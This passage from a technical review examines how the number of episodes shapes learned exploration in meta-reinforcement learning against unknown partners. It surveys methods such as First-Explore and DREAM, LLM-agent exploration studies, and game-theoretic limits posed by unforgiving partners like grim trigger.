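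Two further experiments in PO-Overcooked measure exploration more directly, by counting how often the agent visits the lower room. In the first, Ma and colleagues varied the discount factor and kept the number of episodes at five. With a factor of 0.9, the agent quickly settled on a strategy with no exploration, even though it still received the exploration reward. With 0.99, it explored and had the highest success rate. With 0.999, it also explored, but training became unstable.

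These results agree with the earlier treatment of discounting as a budget. With a factor of 0.9, a reward 30 moves away counts for about 4 per cent of its value. An episode lasts dozens of moves, so anything the agent learns in one episode is worth almost nothing in the next, and a budget of five episodes can amount to less than one in practice. With 0.99, the same reward keeps 74 per cent of its value. With 0.999, it keeps even more, but the total reward varies more from match to match, so it is harder to tell which actions improved it.

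In the second experiment, removing the exploration reward while keeping the discount factor at 0.99 lowered the success rate from 0.553 to 0.173. Removing the identifier as well lowered it to 0.143, close to the best rival method's rate. The complete agent visited the lower room about once per five-episode match, while the agents without the exploration reward learned never to go there.

The budget had not changed, so exploration was worth as much as before, but the first step no longer earned an immediate reward. An agent that goes to the lower room gains nothing unless it also notices what the partner is doing, remembers it and cooks the right dish. It can't do these things early in training, so the visit seems useless. A long training horizon makes exploration worth learning, but in this game it was not enough for the agent to learn to explore.

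### Playing for longer than the agent trained for

An agent can do badly in a match longer than its training horizon. It may explore too little for the new length, or its network may fail in situations that did not occur in training.

Lange and Sprekeler trained agents to explore a maze for one number of moves and tested them on others. The return per move fell as the difference grew, whether the test was longer or shorter than the training. They see a difficulty for robots that must adapt quickly to avoid damage, because training for a short horizon encourages fast adaptation but also favours fixed habits that never discover the best behaviour.

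In the maze, part of the loss comes from the choice of reward. An agent that has learned to collect the small reward keeps collecting it however many moves it has, so its return is steady but mediocre. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a worse failure in two control tasks without partners. The agents were trained on histories of about 20 episodes and then ran for 100. Between episodes 20 and 100, their return fell from 0.642 to 0.339 in one task and from 0.911 to 0.045 in the other. An overlong input didn't cause the drop, because the agents' input was always a window of recent moves of the same length as in training. Too little exploration alone can't explain it either, because the return was good before it collapsed.

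Some agents avoid this collapse. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents for 50 moves with unfamiliar partners and tested them for 500, and their performance stayed stable. The PACE agent trained for 20 hands averages 0.029 chips per hand over 20 hands and 0.046 over 150, so it keeps benefiting from new evidence long after its training horizon. Its encoder probably helps because it averages over hands, and an average over 150 hands looks much like a more precise average over 20.

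Another approach is to give the learning program the time remaining as an input. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) does this for algorithms that train agents. In one version, the algorithm receives the fraction of training time already used and the logarithm of the total. With these two inputs, a single PACE network could in principle learn one strategy for 20 hands and another for 150.

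### Newer agents

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) confirms that remembering an opponent is valuable to a poker agent, but it does not test the effect of the budget. It trains the agent on Kuhn poker and on Leduc Hold'em, a slightly larger game with six cards and two betting rounds. One part of the agent's network summarises each completed hand, and another combines the summaries. The agent uses the combined summary together with its current cards and the current betting.

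To measure the effect of the history, the researchers tested the same trained agent with the history hidden. The table shows the agent's winnings in big blinds per hand (a big blind is a standard unit of betting).

| Game and opponents | History visible | History hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, opponents from training | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Kuhn poker, new opponents | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Leduc Hold'em, opponents from training | +1.10 | +0.54 |
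| Leduc Hold'em, new opponents | +1.16 | +0.52 |

Murgoci and colleagues regard the differences as a lower bound on the gain from adapting to the opponent, but the differences could also overstate that gain. An agent whose history is hidden plays every hand as if it were the first. If it has learned to probe on the first hand, it will probe on every hand and never use the results, and part of the difference will be the loss from this useless probing.

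All the reported matches lasted 100 hands. Murgoci and colleagues tried other lengths in Kuhn poker while tuning the program, but they do not report how the agent's play or winnings changed. They list the fixed horizon as a limitation because the agent cannot play indefinitely without losing information about old hands.

Language models can train for several episodes in the same way. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, had a model with 4 billion parameters play three episodes against the same opponent and write a reflection after each one, which it could read in the next. The reward for each episode is the improvement over the previous one. Over three episodes these improvements add up to

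R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃,

so the objective is the result of the last episode alone. (Training also discounts later episodes, so the terms do not cancel exactly.) In the notation used earlier, N is 3 and K is 2. Losses in the first two episodes are free, and Yang and colleagues accept that their agent may trail others there.

In tic-tac-toe, the agent reached a success rate of 67 per cent, against 60 per cent for a similar method that trains on total reward. In Kuhn poker there was little left to gain, because the same model already reached 64.8 per cent with no extra training. The trained agent reached 65.6 per cent, which Yang and colleagues give as the upper limit. Their main measure also overstates improvement. It counts a match as a success if the agent has succeeded at least once so far, so the score can rise with more episodes even if the agent learns nothing. Every agent trained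 for three episodes, so the study cannot show whether a longer budget leads to more exploration.

*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) also presents an agent that explores first, using what it learns in early matches of the Lux AI competition to play later ones. *CooT* (2025) uses PACE as a baseline, adapting it and its exploration reward to a different set of cooperative partners. Neither paper isolates the effect of the episode budget. The direct evidence that learned exploration changes with the number of episodes against an unknown partner still seems to come mainly from Ma and colleagues' single experiment in Kuhn poker.

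An agent benefits from more episodes only if it has learned to use them. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods with unfamiliar partners in a newer version of Overcooked. The partners kept the same strategy throughout, which should make them easier to learn about. Yet the agents barely improved even over long interactions and often scored lower than simple random baselines.

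Neither method trains the agent to maximise its total reward over a match. Algorithm Distillation trains a network to imitate another program's learning history, from its first random attempts to expert play. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action from a given history, and Jing and colleagues note that it does not learn to explore. These agents had many episodes in which information could have been useful, but their training did not reward them for gathering it. The break-even argument concerns agents that choose their early actions for the sake of later reward, so the result is not a counterexample to it.

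## Why training for a long budget can still fail to produce exploration

An agent may not learn to explore even when there are enough episodes to make exploration worthwhile. The game, the prior and the budget determine the Bayes-optimal policy, but a trained agent has to reach that policy in small steps from random behaviour, and training reinforces only steps that raise its reward. The agent needs two skills, finding information and using it, and neither brings much reward without the other.

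### How an agent learns not to explore

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes how training can teach an agent never to explore. At the start, the agent's actions are close to random, so it cannot reliably use what it discovers. It gives up reward to explore but doesn't collect the later benefit, so matches with exploration earn less than matches without it, and the agent learns to explore less. Once it stops exploring, it has no discoveries to practise with, so it never learns to exploit them.

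Norman and Clune give two conditions for this failure. The agent must take exploratory actions that lower its immediate reward to reach the highest expected total reward, and those actions increase the total only if the agent then exploits reliably.

We can add the second condition to the break-even formula. Let q be the fraction of the later gain that the agent manages to collect. Exploration then pays if

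q p g (N − 1) > c.

The earlier calculations assumed that q is 1. In an untrained agent, q is close to 0, so exploring lowers the total even when the budget is long enough for a competent agent to benefit. A longer budget lowers the q an agent needs to benefit from exploring, but training favours exploration only after the agent has reached that level.

Dark Treasure Rooms, one of the games Norman and Clune use, shows the size of the effect. The agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid and sees only its own coordinates. Eight hidden objects are each worth between −4 and 2 points, with all values equally likely. They return to the same places in every episode, and a match has ten episodes. The agent loses an average of 1 point the first time it tries an unknown object. One object in three has a positive value, and those add an average of 1 point each in every later episode. A competent agent should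 therefore explore in any match of five or more episodes. In a ten-episode match, an agent that revisits every good object in each later episode gains an average of 2 points for each unknown object it tries. An agent that makes only a fifth of those visits loses an average of 0.4 points, so it learns to avoid unknown objects.

### First-Explore

Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, avoids the trap by training two policies with different goals. Training repeats these steps:

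1. The explore policy plays an episode. It can use the record of its own earlier episodes in the same environment.
2. The exploit policy reads that record and plays one episode for the highest reward it can get.
3. The program counts the exploit episode as good if it at least equals the best exploit result so far in that environment. It counts the exploratory episode as good if the exploit episode that follows beats the previous best.
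4. Both policies learn to reproduce the actions from their good episodes.

The program scores the explore policy only on how well the exploit policy performs next, so the explore policy isn't penalized for earning a low reward. Early in training, even random exploration yields some discoveries that the exploit policy can learn to use. As the exploit policy improves, its performance becomes a better measure of how useful the exploration was.

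The number of episodes, N, is used only after training. The program tries different values of k, exploring for k episodes and exploiting for the remaining N − k, and keeps the k with the highest average total in new environments. The result is an explore-then-exploit schedule with a learned policy for each phase. Choosing k requires no retraining, so in principle the same two policies could be used for short and long matches, with a different k for each.

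As usual with such a schedule, the agent can't stop exploring early when it has learned enough. The explore policy is also short-sighted, because it learns to help only the next exploit episode. Norman and Clune give the example of someone who has four days to explore a plain and starts each day at its centre. Walking in a spiral on the first day covers as much new ground as searching one quarter of the plain, but the explorer must then cross old ground on later days.

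### What happened when exploration had a price

Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with three meta-RL methods that train a single policy on total reward. RL² is the network with memory described earlier. VariBAD adds an explicit belief about the task. HyperX adds a bonus that rewards visiting unfamiliar situations and fades to zero during training.

The experiments used three games. In the first, a bandit game, the agent has 100 pulls on ten machines. One machine always gives a reward of 0.5, and the others have unknown average rewards drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0. The second is Dark Treasure Rooms. In the third, Ray Maze, the agent can see three goals but not whether each is worth +1 or −1, and it can collect only one per episode.

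The bandit and treasure games also have versions in which exploration loses no reward on average. In the bandit, the guaranteed reward falls from 0.5 to 0. In the treasure game, no object has a negative value. The table gives average total rewards.

| Method | Bandit, costly exploration | Bandit, free exploration | Treasure Rooms, costly exploration | Treasure Rooms, free exploration | Ray Maze |
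|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | – | 0.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | – | −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 | – | – | – |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 | – | – | – |

Thompson sampling and UCB are standard bandit rules that need no training. Thompson sampling draws one possible average reward for each machine from its belief and plays the machine with the highest draw. UCB adds a bonus to the estimate for each machine it has seldom tried. Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because neither performed well even when exploring didn't require giving up reward.

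The bandit results are the clearest evidence for the trap. Raising the guaranteed payment from 0 to 0.5 can only help an agent that plays well, yet it cut RL²'s total reward by more than half. Four of the five RL² training runs produced agents that pulled the guaranteed machine every time and earned exactly 50. First-Explore spent roughly the first ten pulls exploring, with an average reward near zero, and then did nearly as well as pulling the best machine every time.

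First-Explore also did better when exploring didn't reduce immediate reward, so some of its advantage is unrelated to the trap. But that part is small in the bandit, where First-Explore led RL² by 10.5 points when exploring didn't reduce immediate reward and by 71.6 when it did. In the treasure game, VariBAD earned 86 per cent of First-Explore's total when exploring didn't reduce immediate reward and 10 per cent when it did.

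Insufficient training does not explain the failures. In the treasure game, where exploring is penalized, RL² and VariBAD quickly learned to stay almost still. HyperX moved more at first but also learned to stay mostly still as its exploration bonus faded. Training it for ten times as long made no difference. PACE also fades out its exploration reward, but walking to the lower room of the kitchen only takes its agents time, so they probably had less reason to stop doing it.

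The budgets were also long enough to make exploring worthwhile. Norman and Clune kept matches at ten episodes but made the worst objects less harmful, which lowered the break-even budget for exploring from five episodes to four and then to three. First-Explore's total rose to 3.1 and then 4.4, while the best of the other methods reached 0.3 and then 0.8.

Ray Maze has a much shorter budget of four episodes. Trying an unknown goal loses 0.4 points on average, but has a 30 per cent chance of finding a goal worth 1 point in every later episode. Counting those later episodes, a try is worth 0.5 points in the first episode, 0.2 in the second and −0.1 in the third. The best agent therefore tries one goal, tries another if the first was bad, and then stops trying new goals. It earns at most 0.64 points on average. First-Explore came fairly close with 0.47, while RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on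 the spot.

### Would the trap catch an agent with a partner?

None of these games has a partner, but Norman and Clune's two conditions can also hold in games that do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where one partner in ten always cooperates and the rest play tit-for-tat, an agent that tests its partner gains an average of 2.7 points over 20 rounds if it makes full use of the result. If it ignores the result and cooperates until the last round, testing loses it an average of 0.7 points. To break even, it has to defect in slightly more than a fifth of the rounds where the test has shown defecting to be safe. An untrained agent would also defect by mistake against tit-for-tat, so it would need to defect in a larger share of the safe rounds to break even.

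The trap is probably weaker in Kuhn poker. A player who calls and bets sensibly reaches many showdowns without trying to learn anything, and so keeps getting information to practise with.

First-Explore would need changes to work with some partners. During training, it alternates exploratory and exploit episodes in the same environment. Unlike a maze, a partner with a memory would react to these episodes. The exploit policy also trains only on records of exploratory episodes, so it does not learn to use the cards that an opponent reveals after the switch to exploitation. And because the explore policy ignores its own reward, it has no reason to prefer a probe that loses little reward to one that loses more and reveals the same thing. Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef that explores this way might damage the kitchen, even if its designers penalize damage.

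### DREAM

Training can fail to produce exploration even when exploring doesn't lower an agent's score. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies agents whose first episode does not count towards their score. The Stanford AI Lab explains the difficulty with the example of a robot chef. Finding the ingredients earns nothing if the robot can't cook, and it can't learn to cook until it finds the ingredients. Exploration therefore earns no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it.

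Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, lets the agent learn to exploit before it can explore. In training, every problem has a label, such as a number for each kitchen. The exploitation policy receives a short summary of the label, z, and learns to earn as much as possible with it. A penalty on the amount of information in z removes whatever the policy does not need. The two parts together maximise

E[reward] − λ I(z; label),

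where I(z; label) measures how much z reveals about the label and λ sets the size of the penalty. For a robot chef, z should keep the location of the ingredients and drop the colour of the walls.

The exploration policy then learns to recover z by acting. A network called the decoder predicts z from the history of the exploratory episode, and the reward for each move is

log q(z | history after the move) − log q(z | history before the move) − a small cost,

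where q is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct z. The agent earns more for moves that improve the prediction. At test time there is no label, so the decoder works out z from the exploratory episode and passes it to the exploitation policy.

PACE's identification reward encourages the agent to tell two partners apart even when the difference changes no decision, whereas DREAM's does not. In Kuhn poker, identifying one of 40 equally likely opponents takes about 5.3 bits of information, while choosing among the six best replies takes at most 2.6. An agent with DREAM's reward would in principle seek only the information it needs to choose a reply, although Liu and colleagues did not test DREAM with opponents.

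Liu and colleagues tested whether DREAM ignores useless information. In one grid world, four coloured buses each lead close to one of the possible goals, and the agent has to ride them to find out which goes where. Grey buses also have unknown destinations but never help. DREAM's agent rode the coloured buses and ignored the grey ones. Two methods that train exploration only through the final reward, including a version of RL² with an unscored first episode, did no better than an agent that does not explore. For a simpler bandit problem, Liu and colleagues prove that the amount of training RL² needs relative to DREAM grows exponentially with episode length.

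Thompson sampling fails for another reason, which the Stanford AI Lab illustrates with a 3D room where a sign shows the colour of the correct object. Thompson sampling guesses a colour and then acts as if the guess were true. It never reads the sign, because an agent that already knew the colour would have no reason to.

DREAM's exploration reward does not depend on the number of episodes. This is not a problem when reward in the first episode doesn't count. If every episode counts, DREAM can still ignore the reward in the first one and try to make up for it later, which the Stanford AI Lab reports "works surprisingly well". But it would do so as readily in a two-episode match as in a 100-episode match, so it needs something like First-Explore's search for k to decide whether exploring is worth the lost reward. Norman and Clune also object that DREAM needs labels during training. A new label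 is arbitrary and gives the agent no information, so the agent cannot apply what it has learned to a problem it meets for the first time in training. At test time, the agent relies on the exploratory episode instead of a label, and it also did well on new problems in Liu and colleagues' cooking game. The objection matters less with a fixed pool of training partners, because the agent meets each one many times.

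Researchers can also change the budget during training. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents that search for information with tools, and raises the maximum number of tool uses as the agents improve. Starting with a large budget helped little early on, because unskilled agents often lost the right direction and filled the remaining steps with poor actions. Raising the budget gradually may not work when exploring means giving up reward. An agent that starts with short matches would correctly learn not to explore, and might then be unable to unlearn this when the matches get longer.

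### Agents that explored without a long horizon

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents only to maximise reward, with no exploration bonus or separate exploration policy, and the agents still explored. They expected such exploration to arise only if the same task recurs over several episodes, the agent remembers earlier episodes, and training credits early actions with later rewards.

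Experiments by Rentschler and Roberts supported the first two conditions. They tested an agent on bandits with three machines and scaled the results so that random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1. When each bandit lasted 30 episodes on average, the agent scored 0.70, against 0.61 for Thompson sampling. When each bandit lasted only one episode, the agent scored 0.04. Cutting the agent's memory to a few recent events also reduced its score to about zero.

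The test of the third condition lowered the discount factor between episodes from 0.9 to 0. By the earlier equivalence, this shortens the horizon from ten episodes to one, so no probe is worthwhile. Yet the agent's score in the bandit did not fall much. In a small grid world where the agent had to find a goal and avoid holes, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the bandit agent was exploring by accident. Its network estimates the reward from each machine, and when the agent has little evidence, these estimates vary with random details of its history. The agent therefore sometimes picks an uncertain machine, much as Thompson sampling does. In the grid world, useful exploration takes a sequence of moves, and this variation is a poorer substitute for planning.

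The experiment is consistent with Norman and Clune's result because its training method removes the trap. The agents learned from prerecorded random play, which contained plenty of exploration whatever the agent preferred, so even an agent that preferred not to explore would still learn from what exploration found. The bandit also had no machine with a guaranteed above-average payment, so agents gave up little reward by exploring.

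This suggests starting with records of random play against the training pool when training an agent to meet unknown partners. These records would be easy to collect with simulated partners. The approach would probably work better in Kuhn poker, where random play often reaches a showdown, than in Overcooked, where random moves seldom produce a finished dish.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent might not need this kind of training. It could read in its prompt that 50 rounds remain and reason that testing its partner early is worthwhile. A direct experiment would change only the stated number of rounds and count how often the agent tests its partner. No such experiment with a partner seems to have been published, though several studies are similar.

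In the Horizon task, a psychology experiment described in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), participants see some results from two slot machines and then make either one or six free choices. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) analysed data from 1,392 people and confirmed that the number of choices affects both random exploration and deliberate exploration of the less familiar machine.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, cite a 2023 test in which GPT-3 showed only limited deliberate exploration on the Horizon task. In their own experiments, newer language models that reasoned before answering explored as deliberately as people in a ten-round game with two machines, but fell short of people in a 300-round game with four machines whose payouts drifted. The games differ in much more than length, so the comparison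 does not isolate the effect of the budget.

Studies with other players have varied the stated horizon but did not measure probing. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), firms repeatedly choose how much to produce. When the prompt gave a number of rounds and asked for the highest total profit, the agents recognised that the game was repeated, but they changed their quantities very slowly and explored cautiously. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared a fixed number of rounds with a stated chance of continuing. A model with 32 billion parameters contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the end was uncertain, while smaller models did not change. Even the larger model usually contributed its normal amount in a round labelled as the last in the prompt. It responded to the kind of horizon but did not count down the rounds, which an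 agent must do to stop probing near the end.

Some language-model agents do learn about a partner over several episodes. In *NestRL* (2026), the agent ProAgent cooked with the same partner for five episodes. When partners differed in which recipes they could prepare, its success rate rose from 16 per cent in the first episode to 46 per cent in the fifth. When every partner could prepare every recipe, it started at 87 per cent and hardly changed. The agent may have learned from its failures without probing on purpose. Because every match had five episodes, the result also does not show whether the agent would have behaved differently in a shorter match.

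The most detailed evidence on exploration concerns the choice between partners. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent passed arithmetic questions to one of two other agents for 50 rounds. One answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The prompt listed both records and warned that a partner with few attempts might be underexplored. Over 30 runs, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 mostly settled on one partner within the first few rounds, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two, but in a longer experiment with four different models, it chose the same weak partner in 294 of 297 interactions. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better.

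The prompt did not give the number of remaining rounds, so the agents could not have adjusted to it. Still, committing after a few rounds is a poor policy for a match of 50. Choi and colleagues also tested whether the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow an exploration rule, this time with partners whose success rates were 60 and 40 per cent. The model chose the worse partner in most of the last ten rounds in 50 per cent of runs with the ordinary prompt, in 23 per cent when the prompt included the UCB formula, and in none when a calculator supplied the UCB scores. It could use scores that reflected the value of exploring, but could not reliably compute them.

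UCB does not solve the budget problem, though, because its bonus depends on how many rounds have passed and how often the agent has tried each partner, not on how many rounds remain. An agent that follows it would explore just as much in a 20-round match as in the first 20 rounds of a 150-round match.

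## When probing changes or offends the partner

The break-even formula assumes that a probe causes a loss only once and can benefit the agent in every later episode. If the partner remembers the probe and resents it, the loss can recur too, and a bad probe then does more harm in a longer match.

### A partner who never forgives

Suppose an agent plays N rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner who either always cooperates, with probability p, or plays grim trigger. As in the tit-for-tat example, the agent earns 3N + 2 points against either type if it defects only in the last round.

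If the agent defects from round 1 onwards, it earns 5N points against always-cooperate, which is 2(N − 1) more. Against grim trigger it earns 5 points in round 1 and 1 in each later round. That makes N + 4 in total, or 2(N − 1) less. Early defection therefore pays on average if

p × 2(N − 1) > (1 − p) × 2(N − 1).

The factor 2(N − 1) cancels, so early defection gains points on average only when p > 1/2, whatever the length of the match. When p is 0.1, it loses an average of 6.4 points over 5 rounds, 30.4 over 20 and 158.4 over 100. With tit-for-tat in place of grim trigger, testing the partner gained more as the match got longer.

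N cancels out for other payoffs too. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. Early defection gains (T − R)(N − 1) against always-cooperate and loses (R − P)(N − 1) against grim trigger, so it is worthwhile if p > (R − P)/(T − P). Raising T from 5 to 9 lowers this threshold from 1/2 to 1/4, but N still does not affect it. Waiting does not help either. With the original payoffs, an agent that first defects in round t gains or loses 2(N − t) points, so a later defection has the same threshold but a smaller possible gain or loss.

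By round 2 the agent knows for certain which partner it has, but the information is useless. Defecting is now the best reply to both types, because neither will react to anything the agent does from then on. An agent that could not see its partner's moves would play the same way. Defecting early is a gamble here, because the agent learns its partner's type only after defecting.

We can add lasting damage to the break-even formula. Suppose a probe loses c points immediately. With probability p it reveals a type against which the agent gains g in each later episode, and otherwise the partner takes offence and the agent loses d in each later episode. The probe pays if

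p g (N − 1) > c + (1 − p) d (N − 1).

If pg is larger than (1 − p)d, the break-even budget is 1 + c/(pg − (1 − p)d). Otherwise, no budget is long enough. In the earlier example, the agent gave up 2 points for a one-in-ten chance of gaining 1 point per episode, and broke even at 21 episodes. If the other nine in ten partners react in a way that loses the agent 0.05 points per episode, it needs 38 episodes to break even. If it loses 0.12 points per episode, it never breaks even. A longer match favours probing when the loss happens once and the gain recurs. When the loss recurs too, the decision depends mainly on how likely each reaction is.

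Even a few unforgiving partners can matter. Suppose one partner in ten always cooperates, a small share play grim trigger and the rest play tit-for-tat. The agent repeats the earlier test, defecting in round 1 and cooperating in round 2. If the partner defects in round 2, the agent cooperates again in round 3 in case the partner is playing tit-for-tat. By the time the agent recognises grim trigger, it is on course to finish 2N points behind an agent that never tested.

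| Share of partners who play grim trigger | Shortest match in which the test pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7 rounds |
| 2% | 9 rounds |
| 5% | 13 rounds |
| 8% | 31 rounds |
| 10% | none |

In a 20-round match, the agent should test its partner if 5 per cent of partners are unforgiving, but not if 8 per cent are. Few agents will have a prior accurate enough to tell these cases apart.

### Why no learner can be optimal against both types

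Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, show that no learning algorithm is guaranteed to end up playing the best reply to a partner that may be using either always-cooperate or grim trigger. The agent can distinguish the two only by defecting, and after that it can never get back to mutual cooperation with grim trigger. If it never defects, it forgoes the higher payoff it could have earned by defecting against always-cooperate.

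A Bayes-optimal policy still exists, because it only has to do best on average over the prior. When p is 0.1, this policy cooperates until the last round and so misses an opportunity with one partner in ten.

The difficulty disappears if the agent can start again. Chakraborty and Stone consider an agent that meets several partners in turn, all with the same or similar strategies. Their example is an auctioneer who repeatedly sells goods to a pool of bidders. Each encounter starts with no history, but the agent keeps what it learned from earlier ones.

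In the prisoner's dilemma, a restart affects whether and when to test a partner. Suppose the agent will play N rounds with one partner and then N rounds with another who uses the same strategy. It can cooperate with the first partner until round N − 1, defect there and see the response in the last round. Against grim trigger it loses only 2 points, because the match is almost over. Against always-cooperate it gains 2 points in the first match and 2(N − 1) in the second. When p is 0.1, this test has a positive expected gain in matches of ten rounds or more. The agent should therefore probe early if the probe loses points only once, but wait until near the end of a match if the probe may spoil the relationship, and choose a match where it can accept that damage.

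Chakraborty and Stone designed the LoE-AIM algorithm for partners whose next move depends only on the last k rounds. It treats each possible history of k rounds as a state and looks for the best route through these states. If the agent has not yet seen how a partner responds to a history, the algorithm assumes the response that is best for the agent, which leads it to try unfamiliar histories. If the agent can get from any history to any other, it eventually learns the best reply.

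Grim trigger breaks this condition because, after a defection, no sequence of moves leads back to cooperation. The algorithm's optimism makes this damage more likely, since an agent that has never seen the response to a defection assumes that its partner will keep cooperating, and so it defects. Grim trigger is unforgiving even though it needs to remember only one round. It can defect whenever either player defected in the previous round, and its own defections then keep it defecting.

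Two years later, Chakraborty and Stone's *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* excluded such partners by considering only those against whom the agent can still reach the best reply after any sequence of exploratory moves. The agent must know an upper limit on how many rounds its partner remembers, though not the exact number. It builds a model for each possible memory length and looks for the length beyond which models that assume a longer memory stop giving different predictions.

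With high probability, the algorithm comes close to the best reply within a number of rounds that grows polynomially with several quantities. One is the number of possible histories of the length the partner remembers, which grows exponentially with that length. A game with three players and two actions each has 32,768 possible histories of five rounds and about a billion of ten.

Chakraborty and Stone tested the algorithm in a three-player prisoner's dilemma. The other two players defected if the agent had defected in any of the last five rounds. The algorithm identified this memory length after about 2,000 rounds and played almost optimally after about 16,000. When the other players acted at random half the time, it took about 30,000 rounds. An agent with 50 or 100 episodes could not learn this way and would have to rely much more on its prior.

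The algorithm also protects the agent against partners who do not fit its assumptions. It periodically checks whether the agent has earned less than it could have guaranteed itself. If so, the agent plays safe until it has made up the shortfall. This standard is low in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where an agent can guarantee itself only 1 point per round, the same amount it earns by defecting against a partner who will never cooperate again.

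### Judging a strategy over more than one round

An agent that judges its actions by the reward in the same round can choose badly even with a forgiving partner. Defecting always earns more in that round, but a tit-for-tat partner retaliates one round later, too late to affect how the agent judges the defection.

*Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* solves this problem by judging strategies over blocks of several rounds. Suppose an agent playing against tit-for-tat alternates between cooperating for B rounds and defecting for B rounds. In a cooperative block it earns nothing in the first round and 3 points in each later round, for a total of 3(B − 1). In a block of defection it earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of B + 4. Cooperation therefore looks better only if the blocks last at least four rounds. That minimum rises to seven if the partner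 cooperates only after three cooperative moves in a row.

The agent does not know how slowly its partner reacts, so the paper's algorithm, Follow or Explore, lengthens the blocks as the match goes on. For each block, the algorithm picks from a set of ready-made strategies, which the paper calls experts. It either follows an expert with a good record or, with a probability that falls over time, tries one at random.

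The proven guarantee takes effect very slowly. In one version, block number τ lasts about τ^(1/8) rounds, so blocks don't reach two rounds until block 256, or three until block 6,561. After T rounds, the bound on the average shortfall relative to the best expert is proportional to T^(−1/10), so halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

Simulations with faster-growing blocks gave better results, though they still lasted 20,000 rounds. Follow or Explore learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with a partner that required three cooperative moves in a row. A Bayesian agent that planned eight moves ahead failed to learn this, although it learned much faster against easier partners. When two copies of Follow or Explore played each other, they usually ended up defecting.

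The guarantee also doesn't count irreversible damage. The paper describes an environment in which the agent loses nothing as long as it repeats its first action, whichever that was, but loses in every round after it tries something else. Any sensible learner will try both actions and do much worse than an expert that never switches. The paper therefore compares the learner with what each expert could achieve from the learner's current position. By this standard, an agent that defects after provoking grim trigger does as well as any expert would, because no expert could restore cooperation.

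### A partner who forgives, but too slowly

In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) examine what an agent, Alice, can learn when her partner, Bob, also adapts. The game repeats forever, and Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. She has a finite list of strategies and wants her long-run average payoff to match what she would have averaged by using the best of them from the start.

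In their first example, Alice has two actions and Bob has three. Two of Bob's actions each match one of Alice's, and the third is safe. Alice earns 2 points for a match, 0 for a mismatch and 1 whenever Bob plays safe. Bob is one of two types. One type matches Alice's first action until she tries the second, and then plays safe forever. The other does the reverse. Whatever Alice does in round 1 would permanently offend one of the two types. By choosing at random, she can guarantee an average of at most 1.5 points per round, although she could earn 2 if she knew Bob's type. She cannot learn his type before taking this risk, because the effect of her first move can be irreversible.

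Such a partner is plausible even in a cooperative task. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that someone might reasonably fall back on a safe option if a teammate does not behave as expected.

If Bob always forgives, what happens depends on how quickly he does so. He forgives very slowly under fictitious play, in which he gives the best reply to how often Alice has played each action. If Alice has played one action 1,000 times, Bob keeps matching it until she has played the other 1,001 times. If she tested the other action for only 500 rounds, she would earn nothing, even though it would earn her 2 points per round once Bob switched. A fair test therefore takes longer the more rounds they have already played.

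The table shows what Alice can achieve under different assumptions about Bob.

| Assumption about Bob | Rounds needed to test a strategy | Can Alice be sure of matching her best strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| *Flexible*: he responds within a fixed time, whatever happened before | Fixed | Yes |
| He responds more slowly as the match goes on, but only slightly | Grows more slowly than the fourth root of the rounds already played | Yes |
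| *Open-ended*: if Alice keeps to a strategy for ever, her average ends up the same whatever happened before | No limit | No |
| He may take permanent offence | No test is safe | No |

The third row contains the main result. To prove it, Loftin and Oliehoek use a game in which Alice and Bob each choose one of m actions, and Alice earns 1 point if the actions match and 0 otherwise. For any learning algorithm Alice might use, they construct an open-ended Bob against whom it fails.

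Suppose first that Alice eventually settles on one action. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he still plays at random unless Alice has just played the action she was least likely to settle on, in which case he copies it. She will probably never discover this, so she averages only 1/m points per round when she could have earned 1.

If Alice never stops exploring, Bob instead works out how long she is likely to stay with her current action. He plays at random for that long and starts matching her only if she stays longer. Any action would earn her 1 point per round if she kept to it, but she nearly always switches too soon. If she tests each action for longer, Bob also plays at random for longer.

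Alice could also decide at random whether to settle or to keep exploring. Combining the two constructions shows that every algorithm can fall short by at least

½ × ((m − 2)/m)²

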